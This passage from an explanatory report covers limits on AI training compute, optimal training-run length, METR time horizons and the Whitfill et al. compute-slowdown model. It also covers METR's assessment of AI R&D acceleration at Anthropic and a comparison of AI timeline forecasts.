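| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

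Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay. It estimated that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the delays would push that back to about 2035.

The five-year delay is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so adding one year per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI gets the larger figure because it lets the delays accumulate from one stage to the next. Elsewhere, the same article gives a main estimate of eight months per tenfold increase, instead of a year, and describes four months as plausible.

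The predicted slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's spending. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some projects have also moved faster than the article predicted. Its date for Meta's Hyperion data centre was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Rapid revenue growth may explain part of this, since investors could see returns from existing models without waiting for the next data centre.

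The construction record is more mixed. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024, but Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. At that growth rate, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion would fall somewhat short of that, but within the range of error. Developers can also link several sites for one training run, so training compute can keep growing even if the largest site temporarily stops growing.

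### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run gets more computation from the same chips, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and must choose when to start. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* a year, a run of *L* years delivers effective compute proportional to

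*L* × *g*^(−*L*).

A longer run increases the first factor, but the earlier start reduces the second. Their product is greatest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold, *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches the limit of about nine months (range 6 to 14) that Epoch AI calculated. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length would be about a year.

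On current trends, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The model assumes that developers can add new chips partway through a run. If they could not, growing budgets would be another reason to wait, so the best run length would be shorter.

Epoch AI warns that the end of this trend could slow training compute noticeably, because longer runs have supplied about a third of its growth since 2018. That share is fair for the sample behind it, the largest models of all kinds in the earlier Epoch AI analysis. Runs lengthened 1.53-fold a year, which accounts for 30 per cent of the 4.17-fold yearly growth in training compute.

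Longer training runs account for a smaller share of compute growth in leading language models since 2020. Runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year while compute has grown fivefold a year, so the share is ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5, or 21 per cent. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 2.9-fold if the share were a third. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but these are already scarce.

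### The 2024 projection for 2030

The 2024 study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that power, chip production, training data and latency would each allow, with separate figures for power at one site and across several:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
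| Power across linked data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model and between chips. Each training step must wait for the previous one to finish, so adding chips can shorten a run only up to a point. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this wastes computation. Data centres at opposite ends of the United States would need about 0.11 seconds to synchronise after each step, which allows about 240 million steps in 300 days. At 60 million tokens a step, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance alone is unlikely to be the first limit.

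The study projected that power would run short first, followed by chips. CNAS's assessment suggests that chips have so far been at least as serious a problem. Demand has outgrown supply, even though manufacturers have kept up with the study's projections for chip production. It projected that production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. With chips getting 1.41 times as fast each year, computing power would grow 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold a year, and the measured 2.5-fold is near the top of that range. The study estimated that the world would need closer to 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, since one laboratory might get only a fifth of them. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and at 2.5-fold growth a year the total would pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027.

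The projected training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore still looks physically possible. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, training compute would reach that level in the spring of 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, or in early 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

The study did not assess whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, again finds that current trends could continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trends might end sooner.

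### Three paths from 2026 to 2035

Extending each growth rate for nine years gives very different results. The table starts from a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. The fivefold trend implies a run that large, but no developer has confirmed one. The table scales power from the 2024 study's 6-gigawatt run and assumes that energy efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year.

| | 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.49× a year |
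|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute by 2035 | 2 million-fold | 3,800-fold | 36-fold |
| Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | 5 × 10³³ | 10³¹ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Increase in the cost of a run | 54,000-fold | 105-fold | none |
| Power for that run | 43,000 gigawatts | 80 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts |

The fivefold path is not credible without a transformed economy. A single training run would need about 35 times the combined capacity of all US power plants, which is about 1,200 gigawatts. It would also need more than twice the computation that all the world's AI chips could do in a year, even if their total capacity kept growing 2.5-fold. Robots and AI systems that build factories and power plants might make such growth possible, but then the forecast would be circular, because it is meant to predict when that kind of AI will arrive.

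On the 2.5-fold path, the largest training run keeps a constant share of the world's AI computing, so the total also grows 2.5-fold a year and annual spending reaches $105 trillion. Epoch AI puts AI's current power demand at tens of gigawatts. If it starts at 20 gigawatts, it would reach about 8,000. Training compute could still grow 2.5-fold a year with a slower build-out if the largest run took a rising share of the total. If the total grew 1.8-fold a year, that share would rise from about 0.5 to 9 per cent, annual spending would reach $5.5 trillion, and AI would need a little over 400 gigawatts. This would still be an enormous expansion, and it would require one developer to control a large part of the world's chips.

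On the slowest path, developers keep spending the same amount on each run, so runs grow only as computation gets cheaper. The largest run in 2035 would then be smaller than the one Epoch AI considered feasible for 2030. The world's stock of AI computing could still grow for years, because new chips would add to those already running. This path still assumes that price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, an estimate that depends heavily on one change of chip generation. At 1.3-fold a year, price-performance would improve 11-fold over nine years.

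Growth is more likely to slow in stages than to stay at one rate. If training compute grew fivefold a year until 2028, 2.5-fold until 2030 and 1.49-fold after that, it would increase about 1,100-fold by 2035. On a logarithmic scale, more than 70 per cent of that increase would come in the first four years.

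## What faster or slower compute growth does to AI timelines

Compute growth will probably slow before 2035, but how much that would delay advanced AI depends on what produces better algorithms. If they come mainly from large experiments, algorithmic progress will slow along with compute growth. If they come mainly from researchers' work, and AI can do a growing share of that work, progress could continue or even speed up while compute grows more slowly.

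### The time horizon and its limits

Both arguments depend on a measure of progress, and the usual one is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length here means the time a person needs, not the time the AI system takes.

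According to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, the longest time horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings in seven years. The doubling time has shortened. It averaged about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but is 129 days on a trend fitted from 2023 onwards.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from within METR, extends the two trends to tasks that take a month of work, or 167 hours. AI systems would reach that length at the end of 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and at the end of 2029 if it doubled every seven. A new calculation from the 17-hour horizon of April 2026 gives earlier dates. The horizon would need 3.3 more doublings, which would take until June 2027 at the faster rate and March 2028 at the slower one.

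That starting point is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates of shorter horizons already had large uncertainty. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

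At an 80 per cent success rate, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The two horizons differ by a factor of 11, or 3.4 doublings, so if both double every four months, the 80 per cent horizon is more than a year behind. The tasks are well defined and easy to score, unlike much real work, so even a reliable month-long horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a month.

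### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule: if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fivefold growth is √5, or 2.2-fold, growth. The argument has four steps:

1. The horizon, *Y*, depends on effective compute, which is training compute, *C*, multiplied by the gain from algorithms, *A*. If 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, the growth rates (written *g*) are related by *g*(*Y*) = γ[*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)].
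2. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*, and improvements may get harder to find as algorithms get better. The model assumes that *g*(*A*) is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β.
3. If *E* grows steadily, *g*(*A*) settles at a constant rate. When algorithms improve faster than that, *A*^β outgrows *E*^λ and slows them down, and when they improve more slowly, the opposite happens. The two must therefore grow equally fast, which gives *g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *g*(*E*).
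4. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the developer's total research compute, *R*, then *C* and *E* both grow as fast as *R*. The result is *g*(*Y*) = γ(1 + λ/β) × *g*(*R*).

The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, the coefficient of *g*(*R*) is fixed, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's.

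Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. The fixed number is therefore 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

The derivation leaves out human and AI researchers because it assumes that compute for experiments is what limits progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable.

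### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To check that γ is constant, the team needed models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

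If γ is constant, both families should follow straight lines with the same slope on a chart with logarithmic scales. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat at the top. Meta had trained all its model sizes on the same text, so the balance between text and parameters changed with size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised R² to 0.949.

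With γ at 0.454, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. The same figures imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the usual estimate, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and 30 data points. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, although a more flexible curve should fit somewhat better anyway. The bigger problem is that the test addresses only the first step of the argument. People dispute the second step, in which algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and the test gives no evidence for it.

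### How long a slowdown would delay progress

The team then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would first complete month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than on that trend.

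The delay is longer at 80 per cent because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows. More distant milestones are delayed longer for the same reason. With diminishing returns (the curved fit), even week-long tasks would arrive seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the team made these projections, and it expected its computing costs to triple in 2026. If spending keeps growing faster than in the old plans, the slowdown will come later or be milder, and the delays will be shorter.

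The table applies the same rule to the three growth rates considered earlier for the years to 2035. It starts from a 17-hour horizon in April 2026, assumes each horizon trend corresponds to fivefold compute growth, and changes the rate of compute growth immediately.

| Growth in compute | Horizon doubling time, if it is 7 months at fivefold growth | Month-long tasks | Horizon doubling time, if it is 129 days at fivefold growth | Month-long tasks |
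|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 7 months | March 2028 | 4.2 months | June 2027 |
| 2.5× a year | 12 months | August 2029 | 7.4 months | April 2028 |
| 1.49× a year | 28 months | January 2034 | 17 months | December 2030 |

Compute growth of 2.5-fold a year delays AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by 10 to 17 months. If developers stopped increasing their spending altogether, the delay would be three and a half to six years. By the same rule, halving the horizon's doubling time would require compute to grow 25-fold a year, which the supply of chips could support only briefly.

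However, the rule fits the recent past poorly. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 129 days, so its growth rate rose by about 65 per cent. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, the rule implies that its growth must have sped up to about 14-fold a year. But OpenAI's computing capacity, counted in H100-equivalents, grew only about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Something other than compute growth seems to have sped up progress, possibly reinforcement learning or the use of AI to help with the research.

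### How AI researchers could make up for slower compute

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. They give research labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and give the rest to compute for experiments. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. When the model includes that growth, halving the growth rate of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

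The answer changes if AI does the research, because the supply of AI labour can grow much faster than a company's staff. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year, doubling every four months, to keep the horizon on trend under the appendix's formula. No company could hire that fast, but labour from copies of improving AI models could conceivably grow at that rate.

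This calculation assumes that labour can replace compute fairly smoothly. The main reason to doubt that, identified by Epoch AI, is that the most important algorithmic improvements may show their value only in large training runs. Developers would then need a lot of compute to find them, however many researchers they had, and a software-only acceleration would be less likely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

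The best evidence on the question comes from a single company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. (According to Globaia, Whitfill was one of its four authors.)

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes these conclusions.

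The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Globaia reports that the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The rate of improvement therefore increased 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The later data include models that Anthropic had not released, and excluding them lowers the estimate to about 1.7.

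METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), and other causes multiply that by about 1.15.

If METR is right, progress can accelerate without faster growth in training compute, but compute may still be essential. Anthropic's training compute kept growing while its research sped up, so its record does not show what would have happened if that growth had slowed. METR's finding is also about training compute, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model, improving algorithms depends on compute for experiments.

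Other evidence also indicates that AI is doing more of the work. Anthropic measured how much of its model development Claude carried out. The share that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task and a person approves the result, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. None of the work was fully automated. Claude itself rated the work on a scale from 0 to 5, but its ratings were within one level of the staff's own 97 per cent of the time.

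Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace of progress unless labour were its only constraint.

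The employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and had found in its own research that people are bad at judging such effects. If the answers were accurate, research labour would be growing about as fast as the eightfold rate above requires. But if a 12-fold gain in productivity only doubled the pace of progress, that would suggest something else, such as compute for experiments, was holding research back.

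### Doubts about the doubling

The result is sensitive to how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That figure would be closer to the truth if Anthropic had been behind its competitors in 2025 and was partly catching up. It would be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

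METR gives two more reasons why it might have overestimated the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on other work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if further automation speeds up research again.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment from the company but got free use of its models. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group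 says*. That criticism makes it less likely that Anthropic was just using METR to advertise its progress.

The biggest uncertainty for forecasts is whether the acceleration will continue. The data are consistent with either a one-time jump or a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. Globaia attributes this point to writers at the publication Scheme, who suggest that a single larger training run could have caused the jump. That explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's finding on training compute. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would avoid the conflict, and a commenter on the post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast gains from this kind of training were already ending.

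METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Earlier forecasts had made such a rapid acceleration look unlikely. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast if AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long projects. The median answer was 20.5 per cent among experts and 18 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups doubted that physical compute would grow much faster and thought improvements after pre-training were the most likely to accelerate. METR's findings so far support their view of where any acceleration would come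 from.

### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

AI systems that do research run on chips, so less compute would also mean less AI labour. One 2026 analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a sudden tenfold cut in a developer's research compute, applied equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median case, progress was slower by a factor of about six than if compute had stayed frozen at the level before the cut, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8.

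The slowdown is less than tenfold because the developer keeps its existing models and continues to improve its software. At first, training adds capability at a tenth of the old rate. Better software then makes each remaining chip more useful, and the pace partly recovers. But with fewer chips, the developer needs better software to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. If the cut makes research *n* times as slow at a given level of software, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, progress in the long run becomes slower by a factor of

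*n*^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β)).

For example, if *n* is 4 and β is 1, progress slows by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. If improvements do not get harder to find (β = 0), progress slows only as much as research does. If they get harder to find extremely quickly, progress slows by the full factor of ten.

The answer depends heavily on how much research relies on compute for experiments, which the model's designers estimated by polling AI researchers. It also assumes that compute never grows again, but a developer that could resume fivefold annual growth would need only 1.4 years to make up a tenfold cut.

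### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts repeatedly within a year. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

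The group had used the time horizon to set this milestone, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures: AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All six authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar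 work before 2028.

The group's simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model gave February 2027 when restricted to simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. It gave later dates when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Most of these results rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look.

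The full model also had a poor record on this question. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the simulations that fit the new estimate makes the model match it, but does not correct whatever made the original forecast wrong.

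Some people who take METR's report just as seriously expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. The Scheme writers expect superintelligence around 2030 if the jump came from a larger training run and the real speed-up is only 1.2- to 1.5-fold.

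Broader groups of forecasters gave later dates, though they did so before METR's report. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has a harder test that includes assembling a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from April and May 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

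| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date | Assumption about compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Left to each forecaster |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Left to each forecaster |
| Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | Month-long software tasks, 50% reliability | 2033 | OpenAI's 2025 spending projections |
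| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | Left to each forecaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | Left to each forecaster |

Much of the range comes from forecasters defining their milestones differently. A superhuman AI researcher could exist before AI outperforms leading professionals in every office job, so the forecasts in the first and last rows could in principle both be right. But definitions don't easily explain a gap of more than twenty years, since the AI Futures Project expects the two milestones to be close together. The forecasters evidently disagree about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that outperforms leading professionals in every other office job.

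They also differ in how much a slowdown in compute would affect them. If compute keeps growing fast until 2028, a milestone in 2027 arrives before the slowdown begins. A slowdown would affect a milestone five years away much more. If compute grew fivefold a year for two more years and 2.5-fold a year after that, the remaining three years of progress would take 5.3 years under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a delay of more than two years. The delay could be longer for the latest dates in the table, unless the forecasters had already allowed for slower growth.
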